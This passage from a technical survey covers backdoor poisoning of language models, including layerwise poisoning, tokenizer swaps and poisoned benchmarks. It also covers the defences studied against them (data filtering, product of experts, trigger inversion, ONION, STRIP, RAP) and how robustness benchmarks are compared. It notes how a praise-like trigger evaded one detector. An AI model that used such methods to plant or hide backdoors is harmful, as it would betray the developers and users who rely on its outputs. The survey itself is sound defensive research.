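The tests of the layerwise method used a learning rate of 0.0001, five times the one in Kurita and colleagues' main tests. On SST-2, the layerwise method had a success rate of 56.5%, compared with 18.0% for the gradient penalty, 12.0% for ordinary poisoning and 8.9% for a clean model. When the attacker had only IMDB data, the success rate was still 51.0%. The comparison leaves out Kurita and colleagues' embedding replacement, which had helped a good deal at higher learning rates, so the layerwise method's advantage over their full attack is unclear. When the attacker used SST-2, the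 layerwise method also lowered clean accuracy to 89.5%, three points below the clean model's.

Long reviews dilute the trigger's effect. When the attacker had SST-2 data and the victim had IMDB data, one trigger per review succeeded on 15.0% of reviews and ten succeeded on 55.7%.

The same paper tested triggers made of two words, such as "cf" and "bb" together, and trained the model to ignore either word alone. The success rate on SST-2 was nearly as high, at 54.5%. Someone could test the 30,000 entries in BERT's vocabulary one at a time, but there are about 450 million possible pairs.

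### Changing the tokenizer

A downloaded model comes with a tokenizer, which converts each token to a number that selects its embedding. Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2023), in *Training-free Lexical Backdoor Attacks on Language Models*, tampered with these numbers without changing any weights. If "good" is given the number for a strongly negative word, the classifier receives that word's embedding whenever someone writes "good". In another version, the altered tokenizer keeps the trigger but adds words such as "worst" beside it in the classifier's input, where the user doesn't see them.

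Swapping the numbers for "good" and "great" gave success rates on SST-2 of 81.3% for BERT, 78.1% for RoBERTa and 84.4% for XLNet. Huang and colleagues measured ordinary performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random positive review above a random negative one. BERT's AUC fell only from 90.2% to 89.9%. Adding words raised the success rate to as high as 96.9%, for XLNet, but typically lowered AUC by two or three points.

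The SST-2 success rates are all multiples of 1/32, which suggests that the test used only 32 sentences. If so, BERT's 81.3% could be off by about 14 points.

The method suits a classifier that the victim will use without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning the model with the altered tokenizer would expose it to the substituted token in hundreds of favourable reviews, and it would probably learn to associate that token with praise. The triggers in this test are also among the most common words in reviews, so a user who looked through the classifier's mistakes might soon notice a pattern.

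### Poisoned benchmarks

Recent studies of backdoor removal still test older triggers. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, from November 2026, uses rare words, a fixed phrase and the sentence structure that Qi and colleagues chose in 2021. Newer work on attacks focuses more on how poisoned data reaches the victim.

In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (October 2026) studied attackers who publish poisoned data that improves a model's score on a public benchmark, which gives developers a reason to train on it. One of the three tasks was TweetEval, which sorts tweets into positive, neutral and negative. The trigger was the topic of artificial intelligence, and the attack aimed to make the model label any text about it as negative. As with the "James Bond" trigger, the attacker doesn't have to insert anything into the input.

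Wu and colleagues fine-tuned two generative models, Qwen2.5 (3 billion parameters) and Gemma 3 (4 billion), on 10,000 examples, 10% of which were poisoned. They then measured the backdoor on 300 new texts about AI that weren't negative.

| What the attacker poisoned | What the developer trained on | Qwen's benchmark accuracy | Gemma's benchmark accuracy | Backdoor success rate, Qwen and Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
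| Training data | That training data | 56.5% → 73.8% | 52.0% → 72.6% | 99.7%, 100% |
| Benchmark's test set | The test set itself | 50.5% → 99.96% | 46.8% → 100% | 100%, 100% |
| Benchmark's test set | Paraphrases of the test set | 50.5% → 83.0% | 46.8% → 89.5% | 100%, 100% |
| Benchmark's test set | Paraphrases, without near copies | 50.5% → 80.5% | 46.8% → 88.9% | 100%, 100% |
| Both | The training data | 58.1% → 99.96% | 53.2% → 100% | 100%, 100% |

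Developers sometimes train on test data and may paraphrase it to hide that they did. Paraphrasing preserved the backdoor because the texts were still about AI. In a related experiment on multiple-choice questions, paraphrasing removed every rare-word trigger and nearly every invisible character, but at least 99.5% of the texts about AI kept their topic.

In the last row, the attacker planted a shortcut as well as a backdoor. In both the training data and the benchmark, the wording of the instruction above each genuine tweet revealed the correct label. The models learned to predict the label from the instruction, so their nearly perfect scores are a poor measure of how well they could classify the tweets themselves.

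The gains don't show that poison improves a model. Wu and colleagues compared each fine-tuned model with the same model before fine-tuning, so most of the 17 to 21 points in the first row presumably came from the 9,000 genuine tweets. More poison lowered that gain. When the attacker poisons the test set, the correct label for texts about AI becomes "negative", so a model with the backdoor gets credit for giving that answer.

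Variety among the poisoned texts seems to matter more than repetition. With Qwen, 100 poisoned examples in the training data (a rate of 1%) were enough for a success rate of at least 99%. When the poison came through the test set at a rate of 2%, the model trained on about 200 poisoned examples, but the success rate stayed below 8%. Those examples were copies or paraphrases of only 50 texts, which Wu and colleagues suggest covered too little of the topic for the model to recognise it elsewhere.

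They ran each experiment once and didn't test BERT or any other encoder classifier. BERT learns from labelled examples in much the same way, and earlier attacks on it succeeded at similar rates, so a topic trigger would probably work on BERT too. They didn't establish whether developers would adopt such a dataset.

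## Finding and removing a backdoor

Users who train a classifier on a downloaded dataset can guard against a backdoor by filtering the data or changing the training. If they download a finished classifier instead, they can only examine it, retrain it or screen the reviews that go into it.

### Before training: filtering the data

Suppose a poisoned copy of SST-2 contains 346 negative sentences with the trigger word "cf" added, all labelled positive. A classifier fine-tuned on this data uses the trigger to classify them, so it tends to give them similar internal vectors, some distance from those of genuinely positive sentences. *A Unified Evaluation of Textual Backdoor Learning* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) describes a defence called CUBE that uses this tendency. CUBE clusters all the training examples by their vectors and removes the outliers, and the user trains a new classifier on the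 rest.

CUBE needs the training data but no trusted clean examples. It works only if the poisoned examples form their own clusters. *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining* (2024) describes a test of CUBE on Vicuna-7B, a large language model, with poisoned question-answering data. CUBE confused many clean examples with poisoned ones, and on one dataset the typical example was closer to a neighbouring cluster than to its own. CUBE may work better on sentiment data because there are only two labels.

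ABCS, from July 2026, doesn't try to sort every example correctly. Zhao and Wressnegger (2026), in *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy*, look for a subset that is very unlikely to contain poison and train only on that. They rely on the fact that classifiers usually learn a trigger quickly. After each pass through the data, their program computes the entropy of the prediction for every example x:

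H(x) = −Σ p(c | x) log p(c | x)

where the sum runs over the labels c. A prediction of 99% to 1% has an entropy of 0.06, and one of 80% to 20% has an entropy of 0.50. The program rescales the entropies after each pass to run from 0 to 1, averages them over the passes and keeps the examples with the highest averages. This also throws away easy clean reviews, but a classifier learns little from those anyway.

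After each pass, the program also trains the model on the most uncertain examples, using heavily smoothed labels to widen the gap. Most of these examples are clean, so their entropy rises further above that of the poisoned ones.

When BERT was trained on the selected part of SST-2, the backdoor attack succeeded 4.9% of the time with a rare-word trigger and 12.7% with a sentence-structure trigger. Without a defence, both attacks usually succeed on more than 90% of reviews. Clean accuracy was 92.3% under the rare-word attack and 91.7% under the sentence-structure attack, compared with 92.3% for an undefended BERT in a similar test. With SEEP, a text defence from 2024, the attacks succeeded 7.4% and 10.0% of the time respectively, so neither method is clearly better.

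Most of the ABCS experiments used images, where the whole procedure took about as long as ordinary training. With BERT it takes much longer, because Zhao and Wressnegger made 15 passes through the data to select the examples and ten more to train on them, whereas BERT's makers used three in total. On images, selection was also slightly less reliable at a poisoning rate of 1%, because the classifier learned the trigger more slowly. Clean-label poison such as Kallima's might get through for a similar reason, since the attacker has made those reviews hard to classify.

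### During training: letting a smaller model take the bait

A defender can also leave the poisoned examples in the data and keep the classifier from learning the trigger. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *From Shortcuts to Triggers*, train two models together, a shallow one made from the first few layers of BERT and a full-sized main one. A trigger is easier to learn than sentiment, so the shallow model tends to pick it up. If b and p are the probabilities from the shallow and main models, the loss uses the combined prediction

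p̂ = softmax(log p + β log b)

With β = 1, this multiplies the two models' probabilities for each label and rescales the results to add up to one, which is why the method is called a product of experts.

Suppose a scathing review contains "cf" and has the false label "positive". The shallow model has learned the trigger and gives "positive" a probability of 99%, while the main model gives it 10%. Multiplying the two models' probabilities gives 0.10 × 0.99 = 0.099 for "positive" and 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.009 for "negative", so the combined probability of "positive" is 0.099 / (0.099 + 0.009), or 92%. The review's effect on the main model's weights is proportional to one minus that probability, or 0.08, compared with 0.90 if the main model had trained alone. The review therefore does little to teach the main model to associate "cf" with "positive". After training, the user discards the shallow model.

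The full method, denoised product of experts, adds a step to limit the harm from false labels. The version below runs each example through the main model twice, with different random parts of the model switched off, and penalises disagreement between the two predictions. Each cell gives BERT's backdoor success rate on SST-2, then its clean accuracy.

| Trigger | No defence | Never poisoned | Denoised product of experts |
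|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 97.8%, 90.9% | 11.2%, 91.2% | 6.1%, 91.2% |
| Fixed sentence | 99.8%, 91.3% | 21.9%, 91.2% | 12.6%, 91.5% |
| Sentence structure | 95.8%, 89.7% | 25.2%, 91.2% | 23.0%, 88.9% |
| All three mixed | 96.8%, 89.6% | 20.6%, 91.2% | 12.7%, 89.7% |

All four success rates were lower than those of a model trained without poisoned data, and clean accuracy fell by at most 0.9 points. A different denoising step, which gives less weight to examples that are easy for the shallow model, cut the rate for sentence structure to 14.7% but did worse on the mixture. Liu and colleagues found no version that was best in every case.

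The defender needs the training data and control of the training, but no clean reviews. To choose settings such as β without known poisoned examples, the method uses training examples that the shallow model is sure about and the main model isn't. The method also worked on the large language model Llama 2. On SST-2, it reduced the attack's success rate from 93.8% to 7.3% when the trigger was a rare word and from 95.2% to 19.5% when it was a sentence structure, but lowered clean accuracy by one to two points.

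### After training: working back to the trigger

Someone who has only a finished classifier can try trigger inversion, a search for a short text that makes the classifier give almost every input the same label. But ordinary opinion words do this too. Adding "masterpiece" to a negative review pushes a classifier with no backdoor towards "positive", and universal triggers, even nonsensical ones, can flip the labels of many reviews without any tampering.

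Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CSO-LLM*, deal with this by checking how a candidate trigger changes the model's internal vectors. They tested language models, not encoders, although the smallest, Flan-T5-small, has fewer parameters than BERT. For a candidate trigger z and a suspected target label t, their program minimises

J(z) = M(z) + λC(z)

M is the probability of the correct label minus the probability of label t, averaged over clean reviews with other labels after z is added to them. It approaches −1 when z flips every review with high confidence. C is the average cosine similarity between the direction in which z moves a review's internal vector and the direction from that review to genuine reviews with label t. A word like "masterpiece" gets a high C because it moves a review towards real praise, but a trigger can change the label without moving the review towards genuine reviews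 with that label.

In one poisoned model, the trigger was "Tell me seriously". The token "Effective" scored 0.241 on M and 0.327 on C, and "seriously" scored 0.798 and 0.100. On M alone, "Effective" came first among about 30,000 tokens and "seriously" 830th. With λ = 50, their totals are 16.6 and 5.8, and "seriously" rose to second place. (Some other ranks in the same table don't match the scores printed beside them.)

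The program then extends the 20 best candidates one token at a time until the score barely improves. For a task with two labels, it reports a backdoor if the average of −M over the best few candidates is above 0.9. It needs the model's weights and 50 clean examples, but no training data.

Li and colleagues poisoned 80 copies of Flan-T5-small on SST-2, using two triggers, two poisoning rates, and both correct and false labels. The search found the backdoor in 77 of them and raised no false alarms on ten clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 26%. A faster version searches for embeddings instead of real tokens, so it can't identify the trigger. It found 71 of the 80 backdoors and raised one false alarm. On Qwen3-0.6B, a model several times larger, the full search took 1,400 minutes and the faster one took 20.

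An attacker who knows about the check can choose a trigger that resembles real praise. When the trigger was "magnificent", the full search still found all ten backdoors, but when it was "fabulous magnificent", neither version of the search found any of the ten. The "fabulous magnificent" backdoors were less precise: other words of praise also set them off, with a median success rate of 42%.

### Unlearning from a clean teacher

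*Unlearning Backdoor Attacks for LLMs with Weak-to-Strong Knowledge Distillation* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to remove a backdoor from a poisoned large language model. A clean BERT is fine-tuned on clean reviews, then used as a teacher while the poisoned model trains on the same reviews. The training loss is the sum of three terms, which penalise wrong labels, differences from BERT's output probabilities, and the squared distance between the two models' final internal vectors. An extra layer gives BERT's vectors the same number of dimensions as the larger model's.

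The attacker poisoned the models using IMDB, and the victim then fine-tuned them on SST-2 with LoRA. The table lists the backdoor success rate, followed by clean accuracy.

| Model and trigger | Fine-tuning alone | With the BERT teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, rare word | 99.8%, 96.1% | 2.2%, 95.8% |
| Qwen2.5, rare word | 92.9%, 96.1% | 7.0%, 96.3% |
| Llama 3, fixed sentence | 99.9%, 95.7% | 9.8%, 96.1% |
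| Qwen2.5, fixed sentence | 83.1%, 96.4% | 10.9%, 94.1% |
| Llama 3, sentence structure | 17.3%, 96.2% | 15.6%, 95.6% |

The last row provides little evidence about the defence, because fine-tuning alone had already left almost no backdoor to remove. Most of the defence's effect came from matching the internal vectors. For Llama 3 and the fixed sentence, the attack's success rate was 84.3% without the vector loss and 5.4% without the output loss.

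This method needs the weights and a clean training set. Li and colleagues point out that a defender who already has a clean model for the task could use it instead of repairing the poisoned one. That applies here, since the BERT teacher is a clean sentiment classifier. The larger model may be worth repairing for a few extra points of accuracy, but someone whose poisoned model is a BERT classifier would do better to download BERT again from a trusted source and fine-tune it on the clean reviews.

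### At run time: removing words that don't fit

ONION works on incoming reviews and leaves the classifier alone. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, use the language model GPT-2 to compute a text's perplexity, which is high when its words are hard to predict from the ones before them. For a text of n tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log P(token i | earlier tokens))

The program deletes each word in turn and records the fall in perplexity, p₀ − pᵢ, as that word's suspicion score. It then removes every word that scores above a threshold and passes the rest to the classifier.

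Suppose the review is "A dull cf and lifeless film", with a perplexity of 600. These numbers are invented:

| Deleted word | Perplexity without it | Suspicion score |
|---|---|---|
| cf | 150 | 450 |
| lifeless | 560 | 40 |
| dull | 570 | 30 |
| A | 640 | −40 |
| and | 690 | −90 |
| film | 720 | −120 |

With a threshold of 100, ONION removes only "cf", and the classifier receives "A dull and lifeless film". With a threshold of 0, it would also remove "dull" and "lifeless", leaving "A and film".

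Real scores overlap more than these. The trigger "mb" scored 86.88 in one SST-2 sentence, and the ordinary word "soccer" scored 86.90 in another. Any threshold that removes "mb" would therefore also remove "soccer".

In a test with 912 triggered SST-2 sentences, ONION removed the trigger from 690, and BERT gave the attacker's label to 18% of those. It left the trigger in the other 222, and the backdoor worked on every one. The attack's overall success rate fell from 100% to about 40%, and clean accuracy fell by 0.9 points. Lowering the threshold to 0 cut the success rate to about 16% and reduced accuracy by 1.9 points. ONION doesn't need the classifier's weights or training data, though some clean reviews help set the threshold.

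If the trigger is a sentence structure, the attacker might write "When you watch this film, it is dull and lifeless". The perplexity might be 60, and deleting any one word would change it by only a point or two, so no word stands out. Even if ONION removed a word, the opening clause would remain. On SST-2, Cui and colleagues found that rare-word triggers raised average perplexity by 413, whereas rewriting sentences to fit the trigger structure lowered it by 167, making the poisoned text more predictable to GPT-2 than the original, on average.

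A fixed trigger sentence can also survive ONION, because each of its words fits the words around it. Recent attacks on large language models have the same advantage. In *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026), two backdoors still succeeded on at least 98% of news items after ONION had cleaned them.

### At run time: testing how firmly a label holds

A trigger usually pushes the classifier's margin far higher than ordinary praise does, so changing other words has little effect on the predicted probability. Suppose a genuine positive review has a margin of 3, a triggered one has a margin of 8, and changing a few other words lowers both by 2. The probability of "positive" falls from 95% to 73% for the genuine review, but only from 99.97% to 99.75% for the triggered one.

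STRIP makes several copies of the incoming text, changes each differently and measures the entropy of the predictions. *Defending Against Stealthy Backdoor Attacks* (2022) explains that these predictions should vary less if the text contains a trigger. *RAP* (2021) introduced a method, also called RAP, that adds the same rare word to every text instead. The defender first adjusts that word's embedding so that adding the word clearly lowers the classifier's confidence on clean reviews. *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022) notes that a text probably contains a trigger if the word hardly changes the confidence. Both methods need some clean reviews to set a threshold. STRIP also needs the classifier's outputs, and RAP needs access to its embeddings.

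Liu and colleagues tested all three run-time defences on the poisoned BERT models from their SST-2 experiment. Each cell again gives the backdoor success rate, then clean accuracy.

| Trigger | No defence | ONION | STRIP | RAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 97.8%, 90.9% | 18.8%, 87.8% | 18.8%, 91.2% | 19.1%, 89.2% |
| Fixed sentence | 99.8%, 91.3% | 92.8%, 88.3% | 97.5%, 89.9% | 78.2%, 86.3% |
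| Sentence structure | 95.8%, 89.7% | 93.3%, 86.1% | 95.9%, 85.8% | 50.5%, 87.7% |
| All three mixed | 96.8%, 89.6% | 69.5%, 84.6% | 62.2%, 84.9% | 49.6%, 85.3% |

STRIP, ONION and RAP handle rare-word triggers about equally well, and STRIP does so without losing accuracy. ONION did better here than in its original test but lowered accuracy by three points instead of one, which suggests its threshold was lower here. Only RAP had much effect on attacks triggered by sentence structure, and half of those still succeeded. STRIP may fail on longer triggers because its random changes can damage the trigger as well as the review around it. The training-time defence did far better against every trigger, but a user who has only a finished model can't apply it.

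RAP and STRIP could also misjudge a clean classifier that is extremely confident in every prediction, which some robust training methods can cause. Its predictions would barely change either, so ordinary reviews would look as if they contained a trigger.

### A common set of tests

Many of these comparisons are hard to interpret because researchers make different assumptions about what attackers and defenders can do. Cui and colleagues proposed three standard scenarios, in which the attacker releases a dataset, a pretrained model or a fine-tuned model. They also published OpenBackdoor, a toolkit with 12 attacks and five defences.

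Testers should try several poisoning rates for a poisoned dataset and report whether the poisoned examples keep their original labels. They should test a poisoned pretrained model on several tasks after clean fine-tuning, because the attacker doesn't know which task the victim will use it for. They should test a poisoned fine-tuned model both as released and after further training on clean data. Defenders can use run-time screening in all three scenarios, but they can filter the training set only in the dataset scenario.

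OpenBackdoor also measures the poisoned text itself. Changes in perplexity and in the number of grammatical errors show how easily someone might notice it. To check whether the meaning has survived, the toolkit compares the original and poisoned texts with the Universal Sentence Encoder, the network TextFooler uses. The results for SST-2 were:

| Trigger | Change in perplexity | Change in grammatical errors | Similarity, out of 100 |
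|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | +413 | +0.74 | 93.0 |
| Fixed sentence | −142 | +0.04 | 83.8 |
| Sentence structure | −167 | +0.71 | 66.5 |
| Writing style | +228 | −2.61 | 59.4 |

The two kinds of paraphrase are hard to spot by at least one measure, but they also change the text most. We can't tell from a similarity of 66.5 how many negative reviews have stopped being negative, because sentence vectors are a poor guide to sentiment. The never-poisoned BERT in Liu and colleagues' experiment gives better evidence. It classified 11% of negative sentences as positive when they contained a rare word and 25% when the attacker had paraphrased them. Some of the 14-point difference may come from BERT's mistakes, and some from paraphrases that are no longer clearly negative. To separate the two, people would have to read the paraphrases without seeing the originals.

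This affects defences as well as attacks. If a quarter of the paraphrased reviews no longer read as negative, a perfect defence should leave an attack success rate of about 25%, and a defence that reduced the rate to zero would be misclassifying those reviews.

### Why a low success rate doesn't prove a model is clean

A backdoor success rate applies only to the trigger tested. If the attacker chose "cf" and the tester tries "bb", even a thoroughly poisoned classifier can score about the same as a clean one. Testing every word in the vocabulary would still miss triggers based on word pairs, sentence structures, styles or topics.

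A test can also miss a backdoor by inserting too few triggers, even if they are the right ones. In the layerwise poisoning experiments, a single trigger in a long IMDB review usually failed, while ten together worked more often than not. A tester who inserted only one might have concluded that fine-tuning had removed the backdoor.

Searching the weights doesn't require guessing the trigger, but it can also fail. The ten models with the "fabulous magnificent" backdoor passed both versions of the CSO-LLM test, yet the trigger worked on essentially every review. ONION easily found and removed those two words at run time, but it lowered clean accuracy by 4%. It missed "Tell me seriously", which the CSO-LLM search usually caught. Using both methods would have covered these two triggers, but an attacker could look for a third that evades both.

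## Comparing robustness results across attacks, datasets and models

In Li and colleagues' BERT-Attack paper, TextFooler lowers a BERT classifier's accuracy on IMDB from 90.9% to 13.6%. In Ye and colleagues' SAFER paper, the same attack lowers another BERT classifier's accuracy on IMDB from 91% to 20.1%.

Other teams' figures for undefended BERT under TextFooler vary even more. On IMDB they range from 2.3% (Nguyen and Luu) to 36.2% (Lu and colleagues), and on SST-2 from about 6.6% (Wang and Lin) to 39.8% (Bao and colleagues). Comparing the undefended score from one paper with the defended score from another could therefore show a gain of 30 points even if the defence had no effect.

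### Why one attack gives different numbers

Chance explains only part of the gap between 13.6% and 20.1%. If each team attacked 1,000 random reviews, sampling alone would rarely produce a difference of more than 3.3 points.

Differences between the models are a more likely cause. Each team fine-tunes its own copy of BERT with a different learning rate, random seed and maximum review length, and two copies with the same clean accuracy can have quite different margins. When Ye and colleagues used BERT inside SAFER, they trained only its top layer. If they did the same with the undefended model, it was a very different target from a fully fine-tuned BERT.

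Attack settings also differ between studies. Stricter similarity thresholds alone can cut TextFooler's success rate from about 90% to 11%, while a longer list of candidate words gives the attacker more substitutions to try. On SST-2, teams also train on different versions of the dataset.

The query limit can matter just as much. In their paper on the label-only attack LBA, Guo and colleagues ran TextFooler and TextBugger against BERT with three limits per dataset. The table shows the attack success rates.

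| Reviews | Query limit | TextFooler | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 50 | 13.7% | 32.6% |
| MR | 100 | 51.9% | 58.9% |
| MR | 150 | 73.2% | 63.3% |
| IMDB | 400 | 40.3% | 44.8% |
| IMDB | 700 | 66.0% | 69.8% |
| IMDB | 1,000 | 75.0% | 76.1% |

On MR, TextBugger is the stronger of the two attacks when limited to 100 queries but the weaker at 150, so a test at only one limit could have ranked either attack first.

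*SEP-Attack* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) limited the TextFooler attack to 100 queries on IMDB, where TextFooler's success rate was 7.1%. TextFooler uses one query per word to rank the words, so on an average review of 215 words it runs out of queries before replacing any words. On MR, where 100 queries leave plenty for replacements, the success rate was 47.1%, close to Guo and colleagues' 51.9%.

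### A common set of rules

Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, tried to make defences comparable by setting four limits on every attack:

| Limit | IMDB | AG News |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum sentence similarity | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Maximum candidates per word | 50 | 50 |
| Maximum share of words changed | 10% | 30% |
| Maximum queries | 50 × number of words | 50 × number of words |

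They raised the number of candidates until BERT's accuracy under attack almost stopped falling. The share of words is lower on IMDB because its reviews are much longer. Ten percent of an average IMDB review is about 21 words, while 30% of an average news item is 13 words.

The query limit is very loose, allowing 10,400 queries for a 208-word review, when TextFooler used an average of 488 against undefended BERT. The rules also set no minimum word similarity, the threshold that mattered most when Morris and colleagues removed TFAdjusted's constraints one at a time. Results under these rules are easier to compare, but no person checks the altered texts, so changes of sentiment may still count as successes.

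Li and colleagues also set two rules for defenders. A defence may not use the attacker's synonym list, and a defence that classifies several altered copies of a text must average their scores instead of taking a vote. The next table shows accuracy under TextFooler on AG News when they relaxed each rule. Undefended BERT scored 19.1%.

| Defence | Both rules in force | With the attacker's synonyms | With voting |
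|---|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 31.8% | 46.6% | 78.6% |
| DNE | 28.7% | 44.9% | – |
| ASCC | 28.2% | 39.0% | – |
| RanMASK, 5% of words masked | 21.5% | – | 68.6% |
| RanMASK, 90% of words masked | 37.9% | – | 47.9% |

The rule on synonyms is easy to justify, since real attackers don't share their word lists. The rule on voting is more debatable. A nearly unanimous vote hides from TextFooler the effect of each change it makes, as extreme confidence does, so much of the gain from voting may be false. But SAFER's certificate applies to the vote, so averaging scores tests a different system from the one SAFER proposed. A label-only attack on the voting version would be fairer.

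On IMDB, with both rules in force, undefended BERT kept an accuracy of 10.3% under TextFooler, compared with 29.4% for FreeLB, 39.5% for SAFER and 45.3% for FreeLB++. Li and colleagues introduced FreeLB++ in the same paper, and its advantage depends partly on how well they tuned the other defenses. On AG News, PGD scored 24.8% in the main comparison but 45.2% when they allowed larger changes to the embeddings.

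The ranking of attacks also changes between datasets. TextFooler was more effective against undefended BERT than TextBugger or BERT-Attack on AG News, but less effective than either on IMDB.

Common rules help only if later papers follow them. Bouri and Saoud's 2025 comparison lists the same 10.3% for undefended BERT on IMDB as the 2021 benchmark, but its 9.5% for SAFER is 30 points lower.

### AdvGLUE: the same altered texts for every model

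Another way to compare models is to test them all on one fixed set of altered texts. Wang and colleagues built such a set in 2021 for five GLUE tasks, including SST-2, and called it Adversarial GLUE, or AdvGLUE. They started from GLUE's development sentences and attacked three classifiers: a BERT, a RoBERTa and an ensemble of RoBERTa models. They kept an altered sentence only if it passed four checks:

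1. It fooled all three classifiers, not just the one under attack.
2. The attack had changed at most 15% of the words. (For rewritten sentences, they kept those most similar to the originals.)
3. At least four of five paid workers gave it the same label.
4. That label matched the original one.

On SST-2, TextFooler's success rate was 95.38% before these checks and 8.97% after them. The next table covers all five word-level attacks. SememePSO takes replacements from a dictionary of word meanings, and CompAttack combines typos with several kinds of replacement. The last four columns show why Wang and colleagues rejected sentences, as percentages of all successful adversarial sentences.

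| Attack | Success before | Success after | Didn't fool all three | Too many words changed | Workers disagreed | Workers chose the other label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 95.4% | 9.0% | 63.6% | 11.1% | 10.6% | 5.4% |
| SememePSO | 89.1% | 8.3% | 58.9% | 14.7% | 10.5% | 6.7% |
| TextBugger | 88.1% | 8.9% | 64.9% | 22.4% | 2.3% | 0.5% |
| BERT-Attack | 39.8% | 4.0% | 66.9% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 3.8% |
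| CompAttack | 31.9% | 4.0% | 53.6% | 19.9% | 9.9% | 3.2% |

Wang and colleagues' breakdown for SST-2 doesn't support the claim in their abstract that about 90% of adversarial examples either change the meaning or mislead people. Of every 100 successful TextFooler sentences, about 75 failed the first two checks before anyone had read them. Workers accepted nine of the other 25, disagreed about 11 and gave five the opposite label. The 75 that failed earlier were not necessarily invalid, because a sentence that fools BERT but not RoBERTa can still be a valid adversarial example against BERT.

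Of the sentences workers saw, 37% of TextFooler's and 78% of TextBugger's passed, which fits the idea that typos preserve sentiment better than synonyms. These percentages don't estimate overall validity, because the workers saw a selected group. Limiting the number of changed words probably favored sentences with milder changes. Requiring sentences to fool three classifiers may have had the opposite effect, since a sentence whose sentiment has really changed should "fool" any good classifier.

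The workers' vote would also reject some ordinary sentences. Individual workers labelled 89.2% of unaltered SST-2 sentences correctly. If their mistakes were independent, the chance that at least four of five would get a sentence right is

0.892⁵ + 5 × 0.892⁴ × 0.108 ≈ 0.91

so about 9% of untouched sentences would fail.

### How the models of 2021 scored

The table gives accuracy on ordinary SST-2 development sentences and on AdvGLUE's SST-2 test set. All the models are large versions, and T5 is a text-generating model.

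| Model | Ordinary SST-2 | AdvGLUE SST-2 |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 93.23% | 33.03% |
| DeBERTa | 96.33% | 57.89% |
| RoBERTa | 95.99% | 58.52% |
| ELECTRA | 97.13% | 58.59% |
| T5 | 95.53% | 60.56% |
| RoBERTa trained with FreeLB | 96.44% | 61.69% |
| ALBERT | 95.18% | 66.83% |

The test set has 830 positive sentences and 590 negative ones, so a program that always answered "positive" would score 58.45%. RoBERTa and ELECTRA classified only one or two more sentences correctly than that program would, and DeBERTa scored slightly below it.

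Accuracy under attack starts from a normal sample of reviews, whereas most of AdvGLUE consists of sentences that had already fooled similar models. A score of 33% on AdvGLUE therefore doesn't mean that an attacker can flip two thirds of BERT's predictions. About a third of AdvGLUE's SST-2 sentences (478) come instead from CheckList's irrelevant additions and hand-written tests, and the workers didn't check them.

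Wang and colleagues report results for each type of attack only as averages across the tasks, so the following figures aren't sentiment scores. The last three rows come entirely from tasks about how two texts relate.

| Type of example | BERT | RoBERTa | ALBERT | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 32.0% | 57.2% | 67.6% | 74.9% |
| Similar words (TextFooler) | 42.0% | 56.5% | 66.7% | 65.1% |
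| Words that fit the context (BERT-Attack) | 45.2% | 60.5% | 73.5% | 68.0% |
| Dictionary replacements (SememePSO) | 45.9% | 49.8% | 70.4% | 65.3% |
| Combined word changes (CompAttack) | 33.9% | 55.9% | 59.5% | 62.5% |
| Rewritten sentences | 44.9% | 50.5% | 63.8% | 57.4% |
| Irrelevant additions | 24.2% | 41.9% | 49.1% | 47.2% |
| Hand-written, CheckList | 16.3% | 37.8% | 45.6% | 45.1% |
| Hand-written, StressTest | 23.2% | 28.4% | 39.7% | 52.1% |
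| Hand-written, ANLI | 13.5% | 16.6% | 26.9% | 22.8% |
| Hand-written, AdvSQuAD | 10.5% | 35.1% | 43.9% | 54.4% |

Typos were the hardest word-level change for BERT and the easiest for DeBERTa. Irrelevant additions leave every original word in place, but they hurt all four models more than rewritten sentences did.

### Is the test unfair to BERT and RoBERTa?

Selecting sentences that fool BERT and RoBERTa puts these two models at a disadvantage, because a model that made just as many mistakes on different sentences would score higher. Wang and colleagues reply to this objection that the mistakes are widely shared. ELECTRA was not used to select the sentences, yet it averaged 41.7% over all tasks, compared with RoBERTa's 50.2%.

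However, ELECTRA's low average comes from other tasks, and on sentiment it tied with RoBERTa. The tie is still evidence of transfer, because ELECTRA should have done much better if the sentences exploited weaknesses specific to RoBERTa. Selection also can't easily explain why BERT scored 25 points below RoBERTa, since two of the three classifiers used for selection were based on RoBERTa.

The larger problem is that the selection leaves AdvGLUE with few examples of weaknesses specific to one model, and its construction included no search for such weaknesses in ELECTRA or DeBERTa. Many weaknesses seem to be of this kind, since nearly two thirds of TextFooler's successful sentences did not fool all three classifiers. Wang and Lin did attack each model directly, using the smaller base versions, and the accuracy of BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa on SST-2 fell to between 6% and 9%. RoBERTa's lead on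 AdvGLUE is therefore good evidence that it copes better with texts made to fool other models, but not that it can withstand an attacker who targets it.

### The attack families side by side

The next table collects BERT results from different papers. Where a paper gives only accuracies, the success rate is the fall in accuracy divided by the starting accuracy. SCPN's figure is an average over AdvGLUE's three classifiers, taken before the checks.

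| Attack and year | What the attacker has | Permitted change | Measure | SST-2 | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler, 2019 | Confidence scores | Similar words, any number | Attack success rate | 92.8% | 85.0% |
| LBA, 2026 | Labels, 400 queries | Synonyms, any number | Attack success rate | – | 87.3% |
| PivotAttack, 2026 | Labels, 100 queries | Synonyms | Attack success rate | 30.6% | – |
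| Charmer, 2024 | Confidence scores | Up to ten character edits | Attack success rate | 100% | – |
| Jezabek and Singh's typos, 2022 | 40 queries | Up to ten misspelled words | Attack success rate | 53.8% | 33.4% |
| SCPN, 2018 (tested 2021) | A few submissions | New sentence structure | Attack success rate | 65.4% | – |
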